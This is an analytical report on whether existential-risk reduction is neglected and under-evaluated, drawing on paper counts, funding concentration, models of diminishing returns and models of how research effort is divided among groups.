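# Is existential-risk reduction neglected and under-evaluated, and what follows from how few groups study it?

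## What the claim says and how to test it

Existential-risk reduction aims to lower the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It includes tracking asteroids, limiting nuclear arsenals, watching for engineered pathogens and researching the safety of artificial intelligence. For about two decades, a fairly small circle of philosophers, scientists and donors has argued that this work deserves much more money and labour than it gets. One of their main reasons is that so few people do it.

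A shortage of researchers also makes the value of their work hard to estimate, though this comes up less often. With only a handful of groups, many questions have been answered once or not at all. The shortage can therefore be a reason both to give more and to trust the estimates less. Which reason matters more depends largely on what people found when they eventually investigated such questions.

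### The terms

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that could cause the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples that leave people alive, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian government that takes permanent control of the world.

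A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if it led to extinction or to a collapse without recovery. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) uses a narrower definition of "existential risk" that includes only outcomes that would result in human extinction. A count of researchers under that definition will be lower than one under Bostrom's.

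Some scholars, including Cremer and Kemp (2024) in *Democratising Risk*, reject the broad definition. They point out that under Bostrom's version, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, which most people would probably find odd. They would rather study extinction and collapse separately from the question of which futures are good. This report uses the broad definition from here on because most of the literature does, but the size of the field depends partly on whose values are used to define it.

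A cause area is a broad problem that donors or workers can choose, such as global health, animal welfare or existential risk. Where its boundaries are drawn also affects how pressing it looks. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. Comparing one hand-picked risk with all of global health would favor the risk in the same way.

The moral case for prioritizing existential risk rests mostly on the long future. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would prevent all later human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people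 can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives are at stake, and reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Not everyone accepts the premises, and Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to the people it affects, and on views that give relief of suffering a strong priority over happiness. The arguments below about neglect and evaluation require only that the stakes are large.

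### Neglected, and under-evaluated

Writers use "neglected" for at least three different things.

People who call a problem neglected often mean that few resources go to it, which can be checked by counting. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores neglectedness on a scale that adds two points for every tenfold drop in spending or staff. A problem that gets $100 million a year scores 6, and one that gets $1 million scores 10. These counts are uncertain because obscure groups are easy to miss, so 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million unless someone has searched thoroughly.

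"Neglected" can also mean that a problem gets less than it deserves, which assumes a judgment about what the work is worth. Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in August 2012 and found fewer papers on "human extinction" than on dung beetles. The count shows that few papers used the phrase. It is plausible that humanity ought to study its own extinction more than it studies beetles, but no count of papers can establish that. A search for one phrase also misses papers on asteroid impacts or nuclear winter that do not contain it.

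Finally, a problem may receive few resources because other people value the outcome less than the person choosing does. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about an outcome X times as much as the average person should expect X times the impact from working on it, measured by their own values. Existential risk fits this description fairly well. Most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, so they can neither vote nor pay, and a country that pays for safety receives only a fraction of the benefit. These causes of neglect are reassuring because they have nothing to do with whether the work succeeds. Neglect is less reassuring if informed people looked at the problem and gave up, a possibility that the charity evaluator GiveWell had to consider when it searched for neglected risks in 2013 and 2014.

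From here on, "neglected" means only that few resources go to a problem.

A problem is "under-evaluated" if people have assessed it less often, less independently or with weaker evidence than other problems of similar claimed importance. Neglected problems are often under-evaluated too, but a problem can be one without the other. A government may spend billions on a civil-defence programme that nobody outside the ministry has ever assessed, while a rare disease with only three researchers in the world may have a good randomised trial. More money reduces neglect by definition, but it reduces under-evaluation only if some of it pays for people to check the work, preferably people who did not do it.

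### The argument in steps

1. Few groups work on existential risk.
2. Few groups can examine only a small part of the possibility space, meaning all the risks and responses that could matter, including those that nobody has thought of. Much of it is therefore unexplored.
3. Unexplored territory may hold good opportunities that nobody has taken. To that extent an extra dollar or worker should achieve more than in a crowded field, and one can be more confident in the case for giving.
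4. Unexplored territory also means that the existing estimates rest on few studies by few people. To that extent one should be less confident in them.

Steps 3 and 4 are compatible, and someone who accepts the first two steps has to take both.

Step 2 follows less automatically from step 1 than it seems to. Cremer and Kemp's description of the field supports the inference. They describe it as still relatively small after a decade of fast growth, with most of its centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and with one dominant philosophical approach. Groups with the same definitions and funders will probably search in the same places, so a count of groups may overstate how much they cover. But the inference is weakened by the many people who reduce or study these risks without belonging to the field. 80,000 Hours calls this "indirect effort" and gives the example of ageing,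 where most of the progress has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. Epidemiologists and climate scientists may have covered more than the small number of self-described existential-risk researchers suggests. New money would not necessarily widen the search either. Bostrom feared that it would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods.

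Nobody can say with authority how much of the existential risk is unexplored. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the part from "unforeseen" human causes at about 1 in 30, a fifth of the total. His estimates are reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*. The essay *what percentage of things that could kill us all are other* also considers a share of 20 per cent, and advises people to act as if it were larger, because confidence in any such figure may be misplaced. The share is hard to estimate partly because a catastrophe need not have a single cause that someone could list. The chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* observes that extinction risk tends to emerge where complex social, environmental and economic systems interact, and these are hard to model.

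Step 4 is easier to illustrate. 80,000 Hours once guessed that $100 billion could lower existential risk over the next century by one percentage point. With 10 billion people alive, that would save 100 million expected lives at $1,000 each, not counting future generations. It would not have been surprised if the next billion dollars, spent on the most neglected risks, saved lives for less than $100 each. A more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis, cited in the same article, was about $300,000 per life. The benchmark was the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets and saved a life for around $7,500 in 2017 figures. Existential-risk work would be more than 75 times as cost-effective as bed nets at under $100 per life, but only one-fortieth as cost-effective at Lewis's figure.

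Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century and 80,000 Hours assumed several times that, but this difference explains only a small part of the gap between their estimates. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much risk a given sum would remove, which nobody had measured. 80,000 Hours itself called its figure "more of an informed guess" and GiveWell's "far more solid".

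Estimates of extinction risk can also be further off than most estimates. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares them with a guess at the population of Tanzania. Common knowledge limits that guess to a range of about five orders of magnitude, but the probability of human extinction from bioterrorism by 2050 has no such natural bounds. Deciding how far to discount a high estimate with little evidence behind it is a separate problem, which GiveWell faced when it evaluated the Singularity Institute, an early group working on AI risk.

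### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Step 3 is about marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar or worker does, as opposed to the average one. 80,000 Hours splits it into three factors.

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. Other writers call the first two "importance" and "tractability". Multiplying the factors cancels the middle units and gives the good done per extra dollar. For work instead of money, "extra person" replaces "extra dollar" throughout.

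A hypothetical problem kills a million people and receives $10 million a year. Its scale is 10,000 lives for each percentage point solved. If doubling the resources would solve 10 per cent of the problem, solvability is roughly 0.1 percentage points for each 1 per cent increase in resources. Neglectedness depends on the budget, and here a 1 per cent increase costs $100,000. That $100,000 would save about 1,000 lives, at $100 per life. If the problem already received $1 billion a year and doubling that would still solve 10 per cent of it, the cost would be $10,000 per life.

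Much of the argument depends on whether doubling the budget "would still solve a tenth of" the problem. Neglectedness in this formula is just the inverse of the budget, so any reason for the small budget that counts against spending more has to be reflected in the solvability score. If earlier workers left because nothing worked, doubling the budget will solve much less than a tenth of the problem. According to 80,000 Hours, solvability is also the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast while the others mostly require measurement. Someone who finds that the budget is small and then gives solvability a middling score for lack of a better estimate has assumed most of the conclusion.

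80,000 Hours does not put much weight on the totals. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, which it does not believe. It is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the two scores differ by four points or more, which is a factor of 100.

### Logarithmic returns

The usual reason given for favoring a small field is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours contrasts medicine in the United States, which has over 850,000 doctors, with health in poor countries, where about $5,000 can still save a life.

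A common way to put numbers on this is to let the benefit grow with the logarithm of the resources. If the benefit is k × ln(R), where R is the money already in the field and k is a constant, then every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether it takes the field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Now add $1 million to two fields with the same k:

- In a field with $5 million, the gain is k × ln(6/5), or about 0.18k.
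- In a field with $500 million, it is k × ln(501/500), or about 0.002k.

The same million achieves about 91 times less in the larger field. (The ratio would be 100 for a single extra dollar. It is lower here because a whole million is enough to make a $5 million field noticeably more crowded.)

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argued that this pattern should hold roughly, over a reasonable range, in any area with many separate problems. In medicine, one of his examples, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially. This fits a logarithmic curve, though he allows that other causes may contribute. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same curve in 1978 from the pace of first-rate scientific discoveries.

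Cotton-Barratt's theory breaks down at the very start and end of a field, and much of existential-risk research is close to the start. He thinks early returns may be higher than the curve implies. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, but as the square root of the total in young ones, though contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

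The choice of curve matters a good deal. More generally, the value of the next dollar can be modelled as proportional to 1/R^η, where η = 1 gives logarithmic returns and η = 0.5 gives square-root returns. If both fields in the example had square-root returns, the small one's advantage would shrink from 91 times to about 10. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with η = 0.375, which would reduce the advantage to about 5 times. Other things being equal, a small budget favours a field under all three curves, but the amount of evidence needed about those other things is quite different for an advantage of 91 times than for one of 5.

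### Three quantities to keep apart

Thin research does not push the value of a cause in one direction. It bears on three separate quantities.

The expected value of direct work is the best current guess at what the next dollar or worker achieves by reducing the risk. When there is little research, this guess can be too low because nobody has found the best opportunities. It can also be too high, because people tend to study existential risk when they already think it important. 80,000 Hours accepts that these researchers' estimates of the danger will be biased upward for that reason.

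Confidence in an estimate is how little we expect more evidence to change it, regardless of how high the estimate is. Low confidence is usually a reason to lower a high estimate, but it can be a reason to raise a very small probability, which has much more room to rise than to fall. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, points out that the analysis behind a tiny probability may itself contain a mistake. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

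The value of further research is what one gains by learning something before deciding. Suppose a donor can fund either a proven programme that will save 100 lives or an untried one with a 20 per cent chance of saving 400 and otherwise none. The untried programme would save 80 lives in expectation, so the donor picks the proven one. If a study could reveal in advance whether the untried programme works, the donor would switch one time in five and save 400 lives, and otherwise save 100, for an average of 160. The study is therefore worth up to 60 lives, even though the programme it examines has the lower expected value. If the untried programme were certain to save 80 lives, the study would be worth nothing, because no result could change the decision.

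Bostrom addressed this last quantity when he suggested that funding analysis of existential risks and possible responses was perhaps the most cost-effective way to reduce those risks. One can accept this suggestion while doubting every current estimate of what direct work achieves.

Eight cases follow: a research field, two assessments by GiveWell, four particular risks and one comparison between causes. Each bears on all three quantities: whether later work raised or lowered the estimated value of acting; how far the estimate moved and whether it is now likely to stay put; and whether the research changed what anyone did, or still could. If estimates mostly rose after further study, neglect was a fair sign of missed opportunities. If they mostly fell, the early estimates were too high partly because nobody had checked them. The sample is skewed towards risks that somebody eventually thought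 worth examining, because unexamined risks allow no before-and-after comparison.

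## Existential risk studies: how much research there is, and from how few groups

The first case is the research field, which its members often call existential risk studies. Step 1 of the argument is that few groups work on existential risk, and several people have tried to quantify this. Their results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on the phrase they searched for and the database they used.

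### Counting papers

The best-known count is still Bostrom's (2013), which compared the number of papers on human extinction with the numbers on dung beetles, Star Trek and zinc oxalate. There were about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom thought this was partly because the biggest risks do not suit the ready-made methods of established disciplines. Assessing them also raises unsolved problems in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. He conceded in a footnote that much academic literature deals with individual risks, but he found little work on existential risk as such.

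Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, and the Effective Altruism Forum is its main discussion site. A February 2019 post there, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, repeated the comparison with Google Scholar results since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Dropping the word "global" nearly closed the gap, but insurers use "catastrophic risk" for hurricanes and droughts. Excluding citations cut the beetle results to 1,080, fewer than for the longest list of risks. However, when the author read a sample of both sets, the beetle papers were all about beetles, while many of the others had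 nothing to do with risks to humanity. One commenter questioned whether dung beetles were a fair comparison, since they may be more popular with researchers than antelopes or sea urchins.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to the search terms. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they report a March 2020 search that found 100 papers on human extinction and 2,103 on dung beetles, but also 7,166 on genocide. They argue that Bostrom counts only what meets his narrow criteria, and that searches for nuclear war, pandemics or engineered bioweapons also turn up a huge amount of research. The genocide figure is weak evidence against him because the destruction of one people is not an existential risk under his definition, though Schuster and Woods think the definition is wrong for that reason. Their point about nuclear war and pandemics is stronger, and Bostrom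 already concedes it in his footnote.

Two later counts were based on searches for the field's two main terms. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, searched two databases for each term separately. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for both terms at once.

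| Count | Database | Phrase | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, August 2012 | Scopus | human extinction | under 50 |
| *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, since 2018 | Google Scholar | human extinction | 449 |
| *Endgame Philosophy*, March 2020 | Scopus | human extinction | 100 |
| *Endgame Philosophy*, March 2020 | JSTOR | human extinction | 66,809 |
| Sundaram and Mani, to 2024 | Scopus | existential risk | 455 |
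| Sundaram and Mani, to 2024 | Scopus | global catastrophic risk | 131 |
| Sundaram and Mani, to 2024 | Web of Science | existential risk | 244 |
| Sundaram and Mani, to 2024 | Web of Science | global catastrophic risk | 76 |
| Jehn and colleagues, July 2024 | OpenAlex | either of the last two | 3,437 |

Schuster and Woods searched for the same phrase in two databases and got 100 documents from Scopus and 66,809 from JSTOR. JSTOR searches the full text of articles and may have matched the two words separately, whereas Scopus normally searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. A single count is therefore a very poor measure of the field's size. Comparisons within one database are more useful, and in those, searches for beetles still return far more documents, which suggests that few academics write about human extinction under that name.

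Paper counts also leave out most of what people do about a problem. According to the Forum post, governments and others outside science probably spend far more money and time on human extinction than on dung beetles. The post also points out that a student can start studying beetles by borrowing some bug traps and following a professor to a nearby national park, while human extinction has few classes, few reliable methods and hardly any published lists of open questions. If these obstacles explain why there are so few papers, the low count partly reflects the problem's solvability. Newly funded researchers would face the same obstacles, at least until some of the money went to removing them.

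### The field in its own words

The study by Jehn and colleagues is the most thorough count so far. They began with the 3,437 documents that mentioned either term on 3 July 2024 and grouped them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents cited it too, so that a few famous books would not tie everything together. They dropped documents that shared no references, or only one, with the rest, and these made up roughly half. Then they read titles and abstracts and voted out the clusters that used "existential risk" for something else, such as the danger of an illness to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

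- foundations of the field
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biology
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies and futures

The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling about every three and a third years. Some of these documents mention the risks only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. If resources had grown as fast as papers, an extra unit of work in 2023 would have achieved a fifteenth as much as in 2010 with logarithmic returns, or about a quarter as much with square-root returns. The field was still small in 2023, but estimates from around 2010 of how neglected it is are badly out of date.

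The number of documents dipped in 2020, though the output of science as a whole did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers set aside other subjects to work on COVID-19, a shift that would be easy to see in a field with so few people.

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. Sundaram and Mani found a similar share in Scopus, 64.8 per cent, with 38.8 per cent from other European countries, 3.6 per cent from South and Southeast Asia, 3.4 per cent from South America and 1.1 per cent from Africa. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. Sundaram and Mani searched only English-language work, which must inflate the British and American share somewhat. About three quarters of the authors in Jehn and colleagues'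 data are men, including all ten of the most prolific.

Many of those prolific authors work or worked at four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. Small groups of authors wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food security clusters, but not in the others. Seth Baum, who dominates the foundations cluster, and David Denkenberger, who works on food, have written the most documents overall.

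Food security illustrates both halves of the argument. The cluster began only in 2015, and Jehn and colleagues say the field's foundational texts directly inspired it. As expected in a neglected field (step 3), a handful of people opened a new area of research by asking a question hardly anyone in the field had studied, how to feed the world when crops fail everywhere. But because so few authors wrote most of the work, its estimates have had few independent checks (step 4).

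### What the count misses

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though fear of nuclear weapons helped to start the subject. Asteroids and ecological collapse are also largely missing, and Jehn and colleagues found no document explicitly about great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk. By contrast, around a quarter of each year's publications focus on artificial intelligence, which also comes up in essentially all the other clusters. The United Nations has had different priorities. In a separate study of its digital library, Boyd and Wilson found that 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

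Jehn and colleagues counted documents that use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", which doesn't measure how many people study nuclear war. Physicists and political scientists were studying it for decades before either term existed. The count also misses some of the field's own work, such as a paper Jehn had co-written on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, which mentions neither term.

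How much this outside literature weakens step 2 depends on which questions outside researchers ask. Climate change has one of the largest research communities of any risk, but only two documents in the climate cluster addressed what an existential risk from climate change would be. One used temperature thresholds, calling warming above 3°C catastrophic and above 5°C worse than catastrophic. The other defined it as a threat to the survival and basic needs of anyone from a single person to humanity at large. Neither explains how warming would cause extinction or a collapse without recovery. A large literature on a hazard can leave its existential risk almost unexamined because most researchers have good reasons to study likelier and milder outcomes.

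A lot of research also never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues cite Kirchner and others, who tried to collect research on AI safety and found that only a small fraction had appeared in ordinary academic outlets. Much of the rest is on web forums, and Sundaram and Mani add that some circulates only as shared Google documents. Counting this work would make the field look larger and so less neglected, but not better evaluated, since the work never went through the usual peer review.

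### A few institutes and one main funder

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Much of the work discussed in the previous section came from people who worked there, including Bostrom's definition of existential risk, Ord's 1-in-6 estimate and Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns. Cremer, who wrote the critique with Kemp, also worked there. The institute's researchers kept working after it closed, but a single faculty had been able to shut down the centre of the field.

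The money also comes from few places. In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX briefly became the field's second very large donor, alongside Open Philanthropy, but FTX collapsed that November. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, draws on more than 25 private conversations from early that year, mostly with unnamed senior managers and researchers. He reports that funding had become even more concentrated under Open Philanthropy, and that nuclear security was getting almost nothing from the effective altruism community and perhaps $30 million from philanthropy in total. In a comment on the post, he guessed that AI safety and related problems took more than 60 per cent of the community's resources for catastrophic risk.

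Todd's contacts found it harder than before to identify especially neglected causes or interventions, as one would expect in a growing field. But Todd also thought that the next dollar was worth more than in the past, because donors had less money while opportunities in AI safety had increased dramatically. Marginal returns can rise as a field grows if the opportunities worth funding grow faster than the budget. His evidence is the impressions of people who mostly work in the field and would benefit from more donations, so it should get somewhat less weight.

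Todd also suggested that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to it. Robi Rahman, a commenter, replied that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very inefficiently or was poorly diversified. Todd roughly estimated that if the community has $20 billion to give away, a second opinion that improves future decisions by 10 per cent is worth $2 billion. He added that because $1 billion was about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's capital, the new funder would need to find only one missed grant for every twenty that Open Philanthropy made, provided that each was twice as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants. Another commenter thought this would be hard, because the new funder would have to find such grants consistently and Open Philanthropy would adjust its own giving in response.

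Both sides have a point, but the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends on whether the second funder would judge differently. This has become a practical question. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to signal that it wanted to advise donors beyond the one foundation that had supplied most of its money. More donors make the field's income safer, but if they all take the same advice, they add no independent opinions about what to fund. It is unclear whether funding decisions are less concentrated in 2026 than when Todd wrote.

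Depending on few funders may also affect what people are willing to say. Beard and Levy, in *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, surveyed and interviewed people in the field and found that some had trouble getting funding or had become unwilling to ask certain bodies for it. Cremer has written that she and Kemp lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over their critique, including whether funders might turn against them and their institutions. She does not say that any funder did. Fear of losing funding can be enough to stop someone from writing a criticism, though nobody can count how often that has happened.

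### Whether a narrow group asks narrow questions

Cremer and Kemp first published their critique in December 2021. They call the field's dominant philosophy the "Techno-Utopian Approach" and find three beliefs in it: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. They describe strong longtermism as the view that for some decisions we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. The field's best-known books share much of this outlook, and Cremer and Kemp say its main funders do too.

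Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs affect which risks researchers study and how. A researcher who thinks a vast future is what matters will look for single events that could end it and try to give each a probability. Cremer and Kemp consider this approach too simple, and behind the practice in disaster research and climate science. Disaster researchers usually divide a risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the response. A researcher working from a list of hazards would ask how likely a giant volcanic eruption is, whereas one studying vulnerability would ask why an eruption would starve so many people, and might recommend food reserves that would also help in many other disasters. Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that the field recommends measures that do more harm than good.

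They cite surveys to support the charge that the approach is unrepresentative. In one, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90 per cent of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association were men. They accept that unpopularity does not make a view wrong, but argue that relying on one uncommon view is risky when nobody knows which view is right. They want the field to add other approaches and let a wider public judge its proposals.

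In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Sundaram and colleagues ask how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it, but give no definitive answer. Sundaram and Mani found no institute in Asia or Africa that works explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk. The signatories of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* want the whole community, rather than a few actors and funders, to decide which approaches get support.

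One reply is Bostrom's point that reducing existential risk is a very important concern in many moral theories besides utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp agree about extinction, but say that those theories do not support strong longtermism and may lead to different policies.

The field has also broadened since it began. In Jehn and colleagues' data, the foundations and governance clusters dominated from 2000 to 2010, and research has spread more evenly since. Sundaram and Mani describe a recent wave of work that draws on many disciplines and treats catastrophes as failures of connected systems. This only partly answers the concern that the field is narrow, because a quarter of publications are about one technology.

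The field's harshest critics come from inside it. When they published their paper, Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. In 2024, Cambridge researchers reprinted the paper in an anthology they edited, which shows that the field is not closed to criticism. But outside critics, such as Schuster and Woods, seem to have had much less influence on it.

Bostrom would probably defend some narrowness. He wanted the field to concentrate on machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, synthetic biology and the possibility that we live in a simulation, because he thought those risks were far larger than the ones established disciplines could easily study. If he was right, spreading effort evenly across risks would waste much of it. But to check whether he was right, someone has to study the other risks closely enough to rank them,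 preferably someone who did not start with his ranking. The field has also not followed his list very closely, since only artificial intelligence and biotechnology, of his five subjects, have clusters of their own.

The people who measure the field also belong to it. The study by Jehn and colleagues has nine authors, five of whom work at ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, two of the four organisations that the study singles out. The nine include Kemp and Sundaram, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, some of which are unflattering. But the main critique and the main count share an author, so together they should count for a little less than two independent opinions.

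### How much ten groups can cover

A made-up example shows how having few groups limits coverage. Suppose 200 questions deserve study and each of ten groups has time for ten of them. If the groups pick at random, they will on average examine about 80 questions, or 40 per cent, and only about 17 of those will be examined by more than one group. If the groups divide the list perfectly, they can cover 100 questions, but no group will check another's work.

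Now suppose that all ten groups pick from the same 40 familiar questions, because they read the same books and apply to the same funder. They will examine about 38 of those questions, about 30 of them at least twice, and none of the other 160. The field will look healthy to its members, since almost every question they can name has several papers on it.

If thirty groups pick questions at random from the full list, the number of questions covered roughly doubles, from 80 to about 157, and the number examined by at least two groups rises fivefold, from 17 to about 89. In this example, later groups add less and less coverage but a lot of checking. Much of the benefit of growing a neglected field at this stage would therefore be better-founded confidence in existing answers, although people who argue for growth usually have new discoveries in mind.

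### Ten groups, fewer than two opinions

Checking is worth less when the second group is likely to make the same mistake as the first. Statisticians can say how much less. Suppose that n groups estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many fully independent estimates:

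> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler used this formula in 1985 to show how little a panel of experts gains from members who share information. Ten groups with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent groups (10 ÷ 5.5). With a correlation of 0.2 they count as about 3.6, and with a correlation of 0 they count as ten.

Adding more groups of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred groups are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and an eleventh group raises the effective number only from 1.82 to 1.83. If the eleventh group's errors are unrelated to those of the other ten, and one weights the estimates properly, the number rises to about 2.8, so that group adds more information than the previous nine combined.

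Nobody seems to have measured ρ for existential-risk research, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The groups' shared definitions, institutes and funder suggest that ρ is well above zero. Disagreement between groups does not show that ρ is low. 80,000 Hours and Greg Lewis differed by a factor of 300 over the cost of saving a life, but both estimates could still be far too low or far too high for a reason that neither noticed. The formula also applies only to groups that estimate the same thing. Ten groups with identical assumptions can still study ten different topics, so coverage depends more on how much their choices of topic overlap than on how much their errors do.

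### Models of how scientists divide their work

Many small fields may crowd into the same questions. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether researchers left to themselves would spread out. He pointed out that what is best for a community can differ from what looks best to each member. If every scientist pursues the most promising method, nobody tries the second most promising, which may turn out to be the right one.

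In a small version of his problem, six groups want to solve something, and exactly one of two methods can do it. Method A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one, and method B has a 30 per cent chance. Each group that uses the right method has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If all six choose A because it is more likely to be right, the community succeeds 69 per cent of the time. If four work on A and two on B, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time, the highest rate any split can achieve.

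Kitcher suggested that ambition can partly substitute for coordination. Suppose that the groups care only about credit, and that those on the winning method have equal chances of getting it. One group then chooses B, because it has a 15 per cent chance of credit there alone, but would have only about 11 per cent if it joined the other five on A. With five groups on A and one on B, the community succeeds 83 per cent of the time. That is not ideal, but it is much better than if six groups with no interest in credit all chose A, the more promising method.

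This mechanism is weak in existential-risk research. Researchers get credit for backing an unpopular method when it proves right, but after an extinction nobody would be left to give it. Groups depend instead on what funders think of their approach beforehand. A single large funder could do better than Kitcher's ambitious scientists by deliberately paying two groups to pursue a method it believes is probably wrong. If it funds only what it finds most promising, the community returns to 69 per cent.

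The example also shows why small fields leave things out even when everyone behaves sensibly. With only two groups, the best plan is to put both on method A, which succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each method gets one group. Method B should get a group only once there is a third. Some gaps in a small field are therefore reasonable choices, but the research done so far still provides no evidence about what lies in them.

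Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon built a richer model in 2009. It represented approaches to a topic as squares on a grid. The height of each square represented the significance of its results, and the best approaches formed two hills. Among the simulated scientists who moved around the grid, "followers" preferred squares that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Followers on their own did badly. Mavericks found and explored the hills much faster, and adding a few to a population of followers improved the whole group's results. This seems to be a strong case for funding researchers who try unusual approaches in a field where most people work from the same few texts.

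Later work weakens the case. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson showed in 2015 that errors in the original study had led to some of its conclusions, and that seeking out novelty is not always the best strategy. They also found that learning from others may help little on more rugged landscapes, where neighbouring approaches can have very different value. Johanna Thoma argued in the same year that the original model had unrealistic rules for how scientists move. In her version, a mixture of explorers and followers beats a uniform population, but only if scientists can change topics fairly freely and know something about work unlike their own. Explorers do little for others if nobody reads their work, which is relevant to existential risk studies because the field has no journal of its own.

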